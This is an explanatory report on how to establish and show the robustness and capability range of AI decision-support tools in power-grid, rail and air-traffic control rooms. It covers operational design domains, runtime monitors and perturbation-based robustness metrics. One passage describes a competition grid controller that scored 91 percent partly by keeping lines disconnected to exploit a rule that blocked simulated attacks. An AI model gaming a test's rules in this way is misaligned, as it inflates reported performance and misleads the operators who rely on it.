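# Robustness of AI decision support across operating scenarios, and how to show what a system can handle

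## AI assistants in control rooms and the meaning of robustness

An AI decision-support system, or AI assistant, is software that uses artificial intelligence to recommend actions or warn of problems while a person makes the decision. Organisations that run power grids, railways and air traffic are developing such assistants for their control rooms. Governments have begun to fund them too. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds tools meant to support grid operators in real time. An assistant's robustness is its ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions vary, by chance or by attack. An assistant may do well on ordinary days and badly in a storm, so operators and regulators need a way to know beforehand which situations it can handle.

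### One overloaded line

An operator in a grid control room may see a transmission line carrying 105 percent of the current it can safely bear. The line heats up and expands, and if nothing changes, protection equipment will disconnect it. Its power then flows over the neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and a series of disconnections can end in a blackout. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes how a present-day grid simulator models this. The simulator counts how many steps in a row a line has spent above its limit and disconnects the line when the count passes a set allowance. If the current exceeds a second, higher threshold, the simulator disconnects the line at once.

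The operator's deadline is the moment the line trips, but the decision has to come earlier because a remedy takes time to work. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time the chosen action needs to take effect. If the line will trip in 20 minutes and a power station needs 15 to change its output, the operator has five minutes to choose that remedy.

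The operator can also cut back wind or solar production, charge or discharge batteries, switch lines in or out, or rearrange the connections inside a substation so that power takes another route. Rearranging connections is cheap, but the possible arrangements are hard to search. A substation often has two busbars, the conductors to which its lines, generators and loads connect, and each element can go on either one. A single substation with ten elements therefore has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible assignments (half that if mirror images count once).

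An AI assistant is meant to help with this search. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how an operator would use one. The operator monitors the grid in five-minute steps and tries to spot problems a few hours ahead, using software that flags cases for intervention. For a chosen problem, the assistant recommends an action and gives its predicted effect and a confidence level. For example, it might recommend moving two lines to the other busbar to reduce the loading to 88 percent, with 90 percent confidence. The operator can then accept the recommendation, ask for more information or an explanation, or look for a different action, either with a tool for exploring alternatives or by running power-flow calculations by hand.

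An operator may have good reason to refuse advice that is correct according to the software's model. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tools use inaccurate models and can miss the operator's preferences and important constraints that nobody put into the model. A repair crew at the substation would be one such constraint. The paper's method generates several quite different reconfigurations and uses the expert's feedback on them, which makes the third branch of the loop, replacing the recommendation, much quicker.

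*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a working grid control room. It works up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators a set of plans for avoiding overloads, each with its own trade-off between the security of the grid and the complexity of the plan. People choose the plan and carry it out. According to the paper, the tool still lacks figures for its uncertainty, robustness and reliability, so for this tool at least, the confidence figure in the loop above was still a design goal in 2025.

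After a workshop with operators from all three industries, Mussi and colleagues concluded that railways and air traffic pose much the same problem. A railway dispatcher works with a dense timetable that delays and defects keep disrupting, and can change a train's speed, path or platform, but a local change may spread delays far across the network. In air traffic, a supervisor decides when to split the airspace into more sectors or merge them, so that no controller has too many aircraft to handle. Some of these decisions can wait an hour or two, but others must be made within minutes, for instance when a controller falls ill or the military activates a restricted area. In all three industries, people decide under time pressure, have more possible actions to choose from as the number of lines, trains or flights grows, and rely on forecasts (of weather, demand or repair times) that may be wrong.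 The consequences of an error differ between industries, so a level of performance that is good enough in one may not be in another.

### Two kinds of robustness

The everyday sense of "robust" runs together two properties that an assistant can have separately.

One meaning of robustness is steadiness against errors in the input. Tjhay and colleagues test this by altering the measurements a grid-control agent receives while leaving the simulated grid unchanged. They set a reading to zero, as if a sensor had failed, or change it by a random factor. Their subtler simulated attacks change no value by more than 10 percent, which the grid's own error checks may fail to detect. Because the grid itself has not changed, the right action is still the same, and a robust assistant should keep recommending it or something about as good.

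A storm that takes out two lines poses a different problem from sensor noise. Every measurement may be accurate, but the grid has changed, and yesterday's remedy may now overload something else. The assistant has to find a new answer, possibly in a configuration that never came up in its training. Steadiness doesn't help here and can even mislead, since a program that always recommended doing nothing would be perfectly steady against sensor noise but useless in the storm. Tjhay and colleagues also distinguish local robustness, which concerns behaviour around one particular input, from global robustness, which requires a guarantee. Local results don't establish robustness across kinds of situation, however many a developer collects, because results around calm-day inputs cover only calm days.

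The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines robustness broadly enough to cover both properties. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines a robust system as one that performs as well as it should "under all foreseeable conditions". For the machine-learning component inside a system, EASA divides this into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions, which include rare cases, attacks and data unlike the training data. A component generalises if it performs as well on new data from the intended conditions as on the data used in development. An assistant that generalises well from two years of calm-weather records will cope with next week's calm weather, but this does not show whether it would cope with an ice storm.

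Tjhay and colleagues define resilience as the ability to recover after a disturbance has lowered performance. By this definition, an assistant that gives poor advice for half an hour after a sensor failure and then recovers is resilient but not robust. EASA uses "resilience" to mean continuing to operate while a fault is present, which is closer to what the grid researchers call robustness, so anyone comparing documents from the two industries has to check which meaning is intended. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but, as Tjhay and colleagues observe, offers no detailed method for assessing robustness.

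A scenario is a type of situation that can arise in the operation, such as a normal day, a line out of service or missing measurements. (In grid competitions, a "scenario" is usually one simulated run, so a hundred scenarios may all be of one type.) The capability range is the set of scenarios in which the assistant meets its required performance. A stricter requirement therefore shrinks the range, even if the assistant hasn't changed. A capability indicator is any signal or document from which people can learn whether a scenario lies inside that range, such as a page in the manual, a warning on the screen or a confidence figure beside a recommendation. Aviation guidance uses a related term, operational domain, for the conditions under which designers intend the whole system to work, and a more detailed operational design domain for the machine-learning component.

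### Who holds the decision

The harm a wrong recommendation can do depends on who acts on it. EASA classifies aviation AI systems by how much authority the human user keeps, and this scheme is also useful outside aviation.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the choice of an action | Full |
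| 2A | Decides and acts under direction; the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions with relative independence; the user can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override it on an alert, where safety requires | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

The grid assistant in the loop above would sit at Level 1B whether it offered one option or twenty, as long as the operator made the choice. It would move up to Level 2A if it selected the busbar change and carried it out while the operator could still check and stop every step. EASA assigns the level by the highest capability the system has, and the level stays fixed during operation. The level describes who is in charge and doesn't measure how often the advice is right, so an assistant at Level 1B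 on a calm day is still at Level 1B in a storm, even if its advice has become much worse.

The scheme has grown since 2024. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for automated information work with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision. The earlier concept paper gave guidance only for Levels 1 and 2 and left out reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial, error and reward. This left a gap for anyone applying the guidance to power grids, where much of the research uses reinforcement learning. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of the concept paper for consultation. It covers both reinforcement learning and Level 3, which EASA calls "advanced automation".

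### What an average conceals

Counting an assistant's successes across many test situations can mislead if some of them depend on the rules of the test. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a controller for a 2026 grid-control competition that runs without an operator and uses no learned decision rule. It kept a simulated 118-bus network running to the end in 189 of 208 final-test runs, or 91 percent, partly by exploiting a competition rule. A simulated opponent attacks lines in each region, but an attack fails if any of that region's attackable lines is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps selected lines disconnected to prevent some attacks, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues openly acknowledge. This is sensible in a competition, but storms don't follow such a rule, so the 91 percent doesn't establish the range of conditions the controller could handle on a real grid.

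A single success rate can mislead even without any such peculiarity. Suppose a developer tests a grid assistant on 1,000 situations of four types.

| Scenario | Situations | Handled correctly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| One line out of service | 250 | 235 | 94% |
| Storm, two lines out | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Missing measurements | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 923 | 92.3% |

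The average success rate is 92.3 percent, but the rate for individual types of situation ranges from 98 percent down to 60. An operator who knows only the average will expect about one failure in thirteen situations, but will see three in ten during a storm. The two hardest types account for 50 of the 77 failures, though they include only 150 situations.

The average also depends on the mix of situations. If the developer had chosen 250 situations of each type, the assistant would have scored 80.5 percent with the same four success rates. Both figures are correct, but the first describes a grid on which 60 percent of situations are normal, so it doesn't show how well the assistant would perform during a week of storms.

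The capability range depends partly on the success rate the grid company requires. If it requires 90 percent in each scenario, the range includes normal operation and single-line outages, but at 95 percent only normal operation is left. The rate for missing measurements, in the bottom row, is the least certain. It is based on only 50 situations, so ordinary sampling error puts the true rate anywhere from about 46 to 72 percent, assuming the 50 are a fair sample. The other weak row, storms, has a different cause. Missing measurements are a fault in the input, of the kind that Tjhay and colleagues simulate, while in the storms the grid itself has changed. Better sensors might therefore fix the missing measurements without improving performance in storms.

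### Four ways to establish and show the range

Researchers and regulators differ on how to establish a table like this one for a real assistant, and on how to convey its contents to the operator. EASA has the developer declare in advance the conditions under which the system is meant to work, then supply evidence that it works there. Tjhay and colleagues emphasize measurement, deliberately disturbing the assistant and recording how far its performance falls and how well it recovers. Others want the assistant to report its own limits while it runs. In a grid design that Leyli-abadi and colleagues review, the operator gets an alarm in advance whenever confidence in the available action is low. Mussi and colleagues think much depends on the operator, who should build an accurate picture of the assistant's abilities and limits by exploring its behaviour and seeing the results.

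A company could adopt all four at once, and in places their supporters differ only in emphasis. They disagree on four questions. Can anyone list the scenarios and test them in full? Are the system's confidence estimates reliable in unfamiliar situations? Do capability indicators lead operators to follow the assistant when it is right and override it when it is wrong? And what should certification, the regulator's formal approval, be based on?

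## Declaring the operating conditions in advance

Under EASA's approach, the developer writes down the range of operating conditions before anyone uses the assistant. For a grid company, the declaration might be that the assistant advises when at most one line is out of service and every measurement is arriving. Engineers then know which days to collect training data from, and testers know which days to simulate. Operators can check on their screens whether today qualifies, and the regulator can ask for evidence about a definite set of conditions. If each group worked from its own idea of ordinary operation, the training data might cover only one outage while the manual allowed two, and nobody would notice the mismatch until a second line tripped.

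There is also a statistical reason to declare the operating conditions in advance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a claim about generalisation is a claim about probability, and holds only if the data in operation come from the same distribution as the data used in development. A score of 98 percent on test days is evidence about next month only if next month resembles the test days in the respects that matter, and a developer who cites the score relies on that resemblance whether or not they write those respects down.

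A boundary declared in advance is valuable to a regulator in large part because it can turn out to be wrong. A developer who sets the boundary after a failure can always set it to exclude that failure. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants early on where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie and what the system should not be used for.

### From automated driving to aviation

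The idea comes from automated driving. A car that can drive itself on a dry motorway may not be able to in a snowy village, so the car industry began to specify an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the road types, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The international standard ISO 34503 now sets out how to classify and record these conditions. Shipping and railways have since adapted the idea.

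The aviation industry borrowed the term "ODD" from the car industry but changed its meaning. In cars, the ODD describes the conditions for the whole driving system. EASA calls that system-level description the operational domain (OD) and keeps "ODD" for the machine-learning component inside. According to EASA, the aviation industry has always recorded the conditions a product is designed for, but too informally for a system that learns from data. EASA also considers a system-level description too coarse for choosing training data. For example, "works in daylight" might be enough for the manual of a camera-based landing aid, but the engineers who train its image model need ranges for brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes.

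The ODD can therefore have parameters that the OD lacks. Its ranges can also be narrower, for example with stricter weather limits, if the model performs well enough in only part of the OD. Occasionally they are wider, because training on a broader range can improve the model's performance. EASA wants developers to trace each ODD parameter to its OD counterpart, if it has one, and to state when the permitted range of one parameter depends on the value of another.

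### The DLR method

EASA leaves developers to work out how to produce these descriptions. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a step-by-step procedure and try it on PYCASX, an experimental system for avoiding mid-air collisions. When another aircraft, the "intruder", is on a collision course, PYCASX advises the pilot to climb, descend or turn. It is modelled on the ACAS X family of systems, which look up their advice in precalculated tables that are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks can compress the tables, but with some errors, so researchers have proposed combining them with small lookup tables that restore the exact advice. PYCASX is unusually easy to check because the original table holds the intended answer for every entry, while a grid assistant has no comparable reference.

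The procedure begins with a concept of operations, a plain-language account of who will use the system and how. The developer describes the system in use today, the reasons for changing it, the proposed system, the division of tasks between person and machine, and a set of operational scenarios. In this guidance, a scenario is a sequence of actions in a given setting, which is narrower than the meaning used elsewhere in this report, a type of situation. Some scenarios must show what happens when the system operates outside the conditions it was designed for. The PYCASX concept of operations assumes that both aircraft are in European "type C" airspace and carry ADS-B, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position, speed and altitude. The pilot judges whether the advised manoeuvre is safe before flying it.

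The developer next turns this account into an OD. Werner and colleagues adapt the table format of ISO 34503 and sort conditions into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays fixed, environment covers weather and links to outside infrastructure, and dynamic elements are the aircraft itself and the others around it. The PYCASX table includes these rows, among others:

| Group | Condition | Status | Value |
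|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Altitude | Included | 10,000 to 66,000 ft |
| Scenery | Structures | Excluded | Any |
| Environment | Adverse weather | Excluded | Any |
| Environment | Communication range | Included | At least 20 nautical miles |
| Dynamic elements | Type of intruder | Included | Airplane |
| Dynamic elements | Airspeed of either aircraft | Included | 0 to 600 knots |
| Dynamic elements | Vertical rate of either aircraft | Included | −5,000 to 5,000 ft per minute |
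| Dynamic elements | Own aircraft's vertical rate capability | Included | At least 2,000 ft per minute |

In this format, including a value means that the system works at that value in every combination with the other included values. Nobody may operate the system under an excluded condition. Leaving a condition out means assuming that it has no effect on the system, and the developer has to check that assumption separately. Experts and existing aviation standards help to refine the first draft. The developer then compares the OD with the concept of operations again, because a change in one may require a change in the other. The PYCASX documents could use another such comparison, because the concept of operations limits the system to European airspace while the table includes every latitude and longitude. The mismatch may be harmless, since two aircraft converge in much the same way everywhere,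 but a regulator would want to know which limits apply.

The third step, functional decomposition, splits the system's job into smaller and smaller functions and marks which of them use machine learning. PYCASX has to detect other aircraft, work out whether a collision is imminent and what to advise, and present the advice to the pilot. Only the functions that determine the best advice use machine learning. One component works out vertical manoeuvres and another horizontal ones. They learn from different data, so each needs its own ODD.

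The developer derives the ODD by going through the OD row by row and asking whether each condition matters to the component. The ODD for the vertical component omits height above sea level because only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters. The limits of that difference follow from the OD. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 feet per minute, they close 10,000 feet in the component's 60-second look-ahead period, so the ODD runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The limit of 122,000 feet on horizontal distance is consistent with the same reasoning, as two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each close about 121,500 feet in a minute. The ODD also omits terrain, because other equipment warns of it, but includes flight rules, because they influence how pilots fly and therefore which encounters appear in the data.

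The developer then looks for conditions that the system-level view missed, by examining the sensors, drawing a diagram of everything involved in an encounter and searching existing datasets. For PYCASX, the diagram produced one new parameter, the time a pilot takes to react to the advice. The developer also adds to each row the source of the data (usually a sensor) and the distribution of values the component should expect.

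Werner and colleagues set the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, in line with earlier research, and also assume that satellite positions contain no error. Taken literally, no flight with a human pilot falls inside this ODD. Any reviewer can find the reaction time assumption in its row and object, whereas it could have gone unnoticed in the code. But a working boundary can't include a row that is false on every flight, so somebody would have to replace the zero with a realistic range and rebuild the training data to match.

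The distribution column is also mostly empty. Werner and colleagues fill it in only for parameters with a single fixed value and leave the rest until a developer has collected the data. Yet they criticize the MLEAP research consortium's ODD for the same use case partly because it has no distributions. Their stronger criticism is that it leaves out parameters. It consists of six ranges: the time until the aircraft come too close, the distance between them, their two speeds and two angles. It does not mention the type of aircraft, so a dataset full of helicopters would satisfy it. It also omits how fast the pilot's own aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice. Werner and colleagues count 16 parameters in their own horizontal ODD, including all six of MLEAP's.

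To validate the method, they compared their PYCASX documents with eleven requirements drawn from EASA's objectives and judged eight fully met and three partly met. This shows that the method yields most of the documents it should. They did not measure whether PYCASX performs well inside the boundary or worse outside it.

Another DLR team came closer to such a test, in air traffic control. *Towards an Operational Design Domain for Safe Human-AI Teaming* (Stefani, Jameel and colleagues, 2024) defines an initial ODD for a digital partner that supports controllers, including in the safety-critical task of detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft. The team generated conflict situations from the ODD and ran them in a simulator, some inside the ODD and some outside, to judge whether the approach is feasible in air traffic control. The paper is mainly concerned with what EASA calls collaboration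 (Level 2B), in which tasks can pass back and forth during operation. A wrong ODD boundary is more dangerous there than with an assistant that only advises. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025), the thesis behind the DLR method, arranges an air traffic control example under the same three groups of scenery, environment and dynamic elements. For a controller's partner, scenery might include the shape of the sector, environment might include the weather and surveillance coverage, and dynamic elements might include the number and types of aircraft.

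### Ranges and combinations

While the DLR method starts from descriptions of the operation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data that a model may receive. Its example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly, with speed given as a Mach number (the ratio to the speed of sound). A component that works only during takeoff has an ODD of Mach 0 to 0.4 and −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few takeoff records from below sea level to train on, so the model inside the component has a smaller ODD that starts at zero feet, and the component must prevent data from lower altitudes from reaching the model.

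On a chart, the ranges of Mach number and altitude form a rectangle. One corner, Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, cannot occur, because the aircraft would have to be standing on a runway at that altitude and none exists. Kaakai and colleagues call this an infeasible corner case and cut it off, which leaves a pentagon. They call a point with one parameter at its limit an edge case, and expect the model to behave correctly at edge cases and at every feasible corner.

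With more parameters, the shape becomes a box in many dimensions. It has 2<sup>*n*</sup> corners for *n* parameters, so the six MLEAP ranges have 64. The ODD proper is the part of the box that also satisfies every condition linking one parameter to another:

*a<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *x<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *b<sub>i</sub>* for each parameter *i*, and *g<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is true for each linking condition *j*

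Here *x* is the current situation, *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the limits of parameter *i*, and each *g<sub>j</sub>* is a rule such as "no takeoffs above the highest runway".

A table of separate ranges doesn't show which combinations of values can occur. The PYCASX table permits airspeeds from 0 to 600 knots and altitudes up to 66,000 feet, so under the rules of the format, the declared operating conditions include an airplane flying at 66,000 feet with zero airspeed, which is impossible. Impossible combinations like this mostly waste effort, because a tester who samples evenly across the ranges will run some tests on situations that never arise.

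The main danger is combinations of conditions that occur in operation but were never tested. Suppose a grid company permits one line out of service and 5 percent of measurements missing, and has tested each separately. Its declared conditions then also include a day when a line is out and the missing measurements are those of the neighbouring lines that took over its power. The untested share of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. If the parameters vary independently and the test data cover the middle 90 percent of each one's range, the data cover 81 percent of the combinations for two parameters, 53 percent for six and about 19 percent for sixteen.

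Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format can't express linking conditions or conditions that unfold over time, although EASA asks developers to consider such dependencies. They suggest translating the table into a formal language so that a solver (a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once) could find contradictions in it and test whether a given situation satisfies it. This would add complexity to a format that was attractive because pilots and controllers could read it.

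### What the assistant must be able to do

An ODD lists the conditions an assistant must work in, but not what it must do in them. The program that always recommends doing nothing would run without a fault on every calm day, and the ODD alone would give no reason to reject it. Developers of automated cars therefore pair the ODD with behaviour competencies, which describe what the car must be able to do in those conditions, such as merging into traffic, stopping for a pedestrian or giving way to an ambulance. Testers can combine the two lists into test cases, such as merging in rain, merging at night or stopping for a pedestrian at night.

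For a grid assistant, one competency might be to find an action that brings every line below its limit before the operator's deadline for deciding. Another might be to report when no such action exists. A tester can combine the first competency with the conditions "one line out" and "20 minutes until the next line trips" and see whether the assistant passes. The capability range can't be defined without competencies like these, which state what the assistant must achieve.

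The DLR method gets most of this from the tasks in the concept of operations and from the functional decomposition. Some requirements on ability also appear among the operating conditions, such as the row that requires the pilot's own aircraft to manage a vertical rate of 2,000 feet per minute. That row describes the airplane, because advice to climb at a certain rate is useless if the airplane can't do it. Advice to discharge a battery is also useless to a grid operator whose battery is under repair, so a grid assistant's ODD should include the remedies actually available.

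### Checking the boundary during operation

A declared boundary helps during operation only if a person or a program detects when the grid crosses it. A runtime monitor is a separate check that does this automatically. For the one-sentence grid boundary, a simple program would count the lines out of service from the switch positions, and the missing measurements, every five minutes. If at most one line was out and no measurements were missing, it would let the recommendation through. Otherwise, it would withhold the recommendation or attach a warning. For a more detailed ODD, it would test each range and then each linking condition. Such a monitor needs no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

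Werner and colleagues note that some parameters, such as the weather in a camera image, have no sensor of their own. Developers still have to list them to collect the right training data, but a monitor can check them only indirectly, if at all. Distributions are also hard to monitor, because no single reading can violate one. During a month of maintenance in which one line is always out, every day would be inside the grid boundary, but single-line outages made up only 250 of the 850 situations inside that boundary in the invented test of 1,000. A monitor would need many readings to establish that the mix had changed, and meanwhile the expected success rate would have dropped to 94 percent, the assistant's rate with one line out.

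The worst failures come from conditions that nobody listed. Kaakai and colleagues show this by leaving air temperature out of their flight envelope. The Mach number depends on temperature as well as airspeed, so in air warmer than that of the training data, the same readings can correspond to different flight conditions. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, their model gives a response suited to Mach 0.225. The monitor raises no alarm because both readings are well within their ranges.

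Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data and doubt that monitoring can catch them, because engineers who knew how to detect them would already have put the missing condition on the list. Out-of-distribution detection, which compares an input with the development data as a whole, wouldn't obviously help, because the altitude and speed both look familiar and the temperature isn't among the inputs. A check on outputs can catch the error when the model's response falls outside its permitted range. Otherwise, protection depends on how thoroughly the developers searched for relevant conditions.

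A grid assistant could fail in a heatwave. A power line cools more slowly in hot, still air, so it can safely carry less current. If the developers trained the assistant on spring data with one fixed limit per line, it might recommend loading a line to 95 percent of a limit that is too high for the weather. A monitor that checks only for line outages and missing measurements would find neither and let the advice through.

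Data errors can also make a point outside the operational design domain appear to be inside it. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a scaling mistake that turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, an ordinary altitude for a takeoff component. A range check would accept the wrong value, but comparing it with an independent second source could expose the error.

A monitor can also raise false alarms if the developer drew the boundary too tightly. In the takeoff example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4. An operator flying them would keep getting alarms during normal takeoffs until the developer extended the range to Mach 0.5, which would require data and tests for the added part. Kaakai and colleagues expect such corrections to come from testing and from experience in service, so "declared in advance" has to mean declared before each version. Whether the corrections ever end depends on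 whether anyone can list the conditions completely.

### What a boundary costs

The invented test shows what a company gives up by drawing a boundary. This table compares four boundaries for the same assistant.

| Declared boundary | Situations inside | Success inside | Failures inside | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 92.3% | 77 | 0 |
| All measurements present | 950 | 94.0% | 57 | 30 |
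| At most one line out, all measurements present | 850 | 96.8% | 27 | 100 |
| No line out, all measurements present | 600 | 98.0% | 12 | 335 |

The third row shows the one-sentence boundary from the start of this section. It keeps 850 situations and raises the success rate to 96.8 percent, but the assistant would have handled 100 of the 150 excluded situations correctly. The company therefore loses two good recommendations for every bad one it avoids, and it loses them during storms and sensor failures, when operators may most want help.

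The 96.8 percent is an average, and the success rate for single-line outages is lower. If the company requires 95 percent in every scenario, the declared range is wider than the capability range. To make the two match, a developer has to report the success rate for each scenario in the declared range as well as the overall rate.

Whether the exclusion is worthwhile depends on how well operators would do without the assistant. Suppose that they would otherwise follow every recommendation. The assistant is right in 100 of the 150 excluded situations, so withholding its advice helps only if operators working alone would get more than 100 right. They would get 120 right at 80 percent accuracy, but only 75 at 50 percent. Operators who are right 65 percent of the time on their own would do better with the assistant in storms, where it is right 70 percent of the time, and without it when measurements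 are missing, where it is right 60 percent of the time. The best boundary for them is the one in the second row, which requires only that all measurements be present.

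## Measuring performance under disturbance

The best boundary for those operators depended on measured success rates, so nobody could have found it from a declaration alone. This is the basic argument for the second view. A declared range is a statement of intent, and it becomes credible only when someone has tested the assistant in each scenario and recorded how well it did.

Measurement is also practical, because a grid company can test a supplier's assistant without seeing its code or training data, and can repeat the tests after every update. A boundary that allows up to 5 percent of measurements to be missing accepts 4.9 percent and excludes 5.1 percent, while a curve of success against missing measurements would show whether performance drops sharply there or hardly changes. Most importantly, a test can show that the developer is wrong about how well the system performs, which a document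 review like the one for PYCASX can't do.

### Disturbing the readings and leaving the grid alone

Tjhay and colleagues run their tests in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator. Marot, Donnot and Kelly (2021) presented it in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* as the basis of a competition for reinforcement learning programs. They wanted a simulator that could reproduce two problems of real grids, uncertain renewable power and sudden line losses.

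*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents, the programs under test, interact with a simulator in a benchmark built on Grid2Op. The smallest grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads, and a run on it lasts up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. At each step, the simulator triggers any random events, carries out the agents' actions, applies planned maintenance and calculates the new power flows. A line that stays overloaded for more than three steps in a row disconnects. The run ends early if part of the grid becomes cut off or demand goes unmet.

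After each step, the agent receives a score called the reward. For tasks that involve adjusting generators and batteries, Marchesini and colleagues use a reward based on how heavily the lines are loaded:

*r* = 1 − (sum of *ρ<sub>l</sub>* over all connected lines) / (number of connected lines)

Here *ρ<sub>l</sub>* is the current on line *l* as a fraction of its limit, so lightly loaded lines earn a high reward. The choice of reward strongly affects what a robustness test can detect. If 19 of the 20 lines are at 50 percent of their limits and the last is at 105 percent, the reward is 0.4725. It is the same if all 20 lines are at 52.75 percent, although only the first grid is about to lose a line. For switching tasks, Marchesini and colleagues use a different reward that penalises overloads separately.

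To test robustness, Tjhay and colleagues put a second program, a perturbation agent, between the simulator and the agent under test. The perturbation agent alters the readings, the agent under test chooses an action from the altered readings, and the simulator applies that action to the true grid. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes the same arrangement formally. When the true state is *s*, the agent receives another state *s<sub>adv</sub>* from a permitted set Ξ(*s*), whose size limits how much the attacker can change.

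Results are easier to interpret when the tester changes the agent's readings and leaves the grid alone. If the tester removed a line and the reward fell, part of the fall might be unavoidable, because even a perfect controller has fewer options on a damaged grid. When only the readings change, the same remedies remain available, and the tester can compare two runs that start out identical except for those readings.

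I would be wrong, though, to blame the agent for the whole difference.

Suppose a line is at 105 percent of its limit and tampering lowers the reading to 95. On another day the line is at 95 percent and the reading is correct. If everything else looks the same, no agent can tell the two days apart. A fairer reference than the result of an undisturbed run would be the best result any controller could achieve with the same altered readings, but that is much harder to calculate.

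### Three kinds of disturbance

Tjhay and colleagues use three perturbation agents. The first produces random measurement faults such as dead sensors. The second looks for the small changes, up to 10 percent per value, that do the most damage. The third learns when to interfere.

A small invented example shows why adversarial errors are so much more harmful than random ones. Suppose an agent uses 100 readings and scores the right action 5 points above the next best. Changing any one reading by 10 percent moves this margin by 0.1 points. If all 100 readings are off by 10 percent in random directions, most of the errors cancel, and the typical shift is 0.1 × √100 = 1 point. The errors would wipe out the margin less than once in three million tries. An attacker who also changes every reading by 10 percent, but always in the harmful direction, shifts the margin by 10 points and changes the decision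 every time.

Wrong advice does much more harm when a power line is near its limit than on a quiet night, so an attacker that can interfere on only a few steps does best to save them for the evening peak. A program can learn this timing through reinforcement learning if its reward is the harm it causes.

For both kinds of attack, the measured damage is only the worst that the search found. A better attacker might find something worse, so a good score against a weak attacker is little evidence of robustness. The problem is greater when the developer has used the same attacker in training and testing. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* proposes exposing the agent to altered states while it learns. This is a sensible defence, but the final test then needs attacks that weren't used in training.

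The three results also shouldn't be averaged. A company can estimate from its maintenance records how often sensors fail, but it has no comparable figure for how often a capable attacker will alter its readings.

### Putting numbers on robustness

Tjhay and colleagues measure robustness by how a disturbance affects the agent's reward and the stability of its decisions. The table below gives simple forms of such measures. An apostrophe marks the disturbed run, and *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*.

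| Measure | Simple form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward loss | Δ*R* = Σ*r<sub>t</sub>* − Σ*r′<sub>t</sub>* | Total cost of the disturbance over a run |
| Changed decisions | *F* = *C* / *T′* | Share of the *T′* steps on which altered readings lead to a different action (*C* is the number of such steps) |
| Similarity of actions | *S* = *n*(*A* ∩ *A′*) / *n*(*A* ∪ *A′*) | Switching operations common to both actions, as a share of those in either |
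| Steps before grid failure | *T′* | How long the grid lasts under disturbance |
| Reward per action | *Q* = Σ*r′<sub>t</sub>* / *N′* | Reward earned for each of the agent's *N′* interventions |
| Weak-spot inputs | *V<sub>i</sub>* = mean Δ*R* with only input *i* altered | Harm that errors in one particular reading can do |

An evaluator can count the decisions a disturbance changes by giving the agent both the true and the altered readings of the same grid at each step and comparing its two choices. Comparing separate disturbed and undisturbed runs can give a misleading count, because once the disturbed agent takes a different action, its grid differs from the undisturbed one and the right actions may differ too.

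The measures can disagree sharply about the same run. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step, or 4,032 over an undisturbed run of 8,064 steps. In the disturbed run, it makes a single different decision, which causes a blackout after 2,016 steps. The agent has changed 0.05 percent of its decisions and lost 75 percent of its reward. Now suppose that another agent has two equally good busbar arrangements to choose from, and that noise makes it pick the other one on half of all steps. It has changed 50 percent of its decisions and lost no reward. (An operator might still stop listening to an assistant that kept changing its mind.)

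Similarity of actions, *S*, is meant to separate small changes in advice from large ones. If the original advice was to move lines 1 and 2 to the other busbar and the new advice is to move lines 2 and 3, the two share one operation out of three, so *S* is 1/3. *S* is more informative about the agent than about the grid, where a single switch may make the difference between a remedy and an overload.

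Reward per action can reveal an agent that keeps its reward high by intervening constantly. A reward of 4,032 from 40 actions is about 101 per action, while the same reward from 400 actions is about 10. In a control room, people would have to check and carry out those extra 360 actions.

The weak-spot measure is probably the most useful to an engineer because it identifies the sensors that most need a backup. However, it alters only one input at a time, so it can miss two changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs to test.

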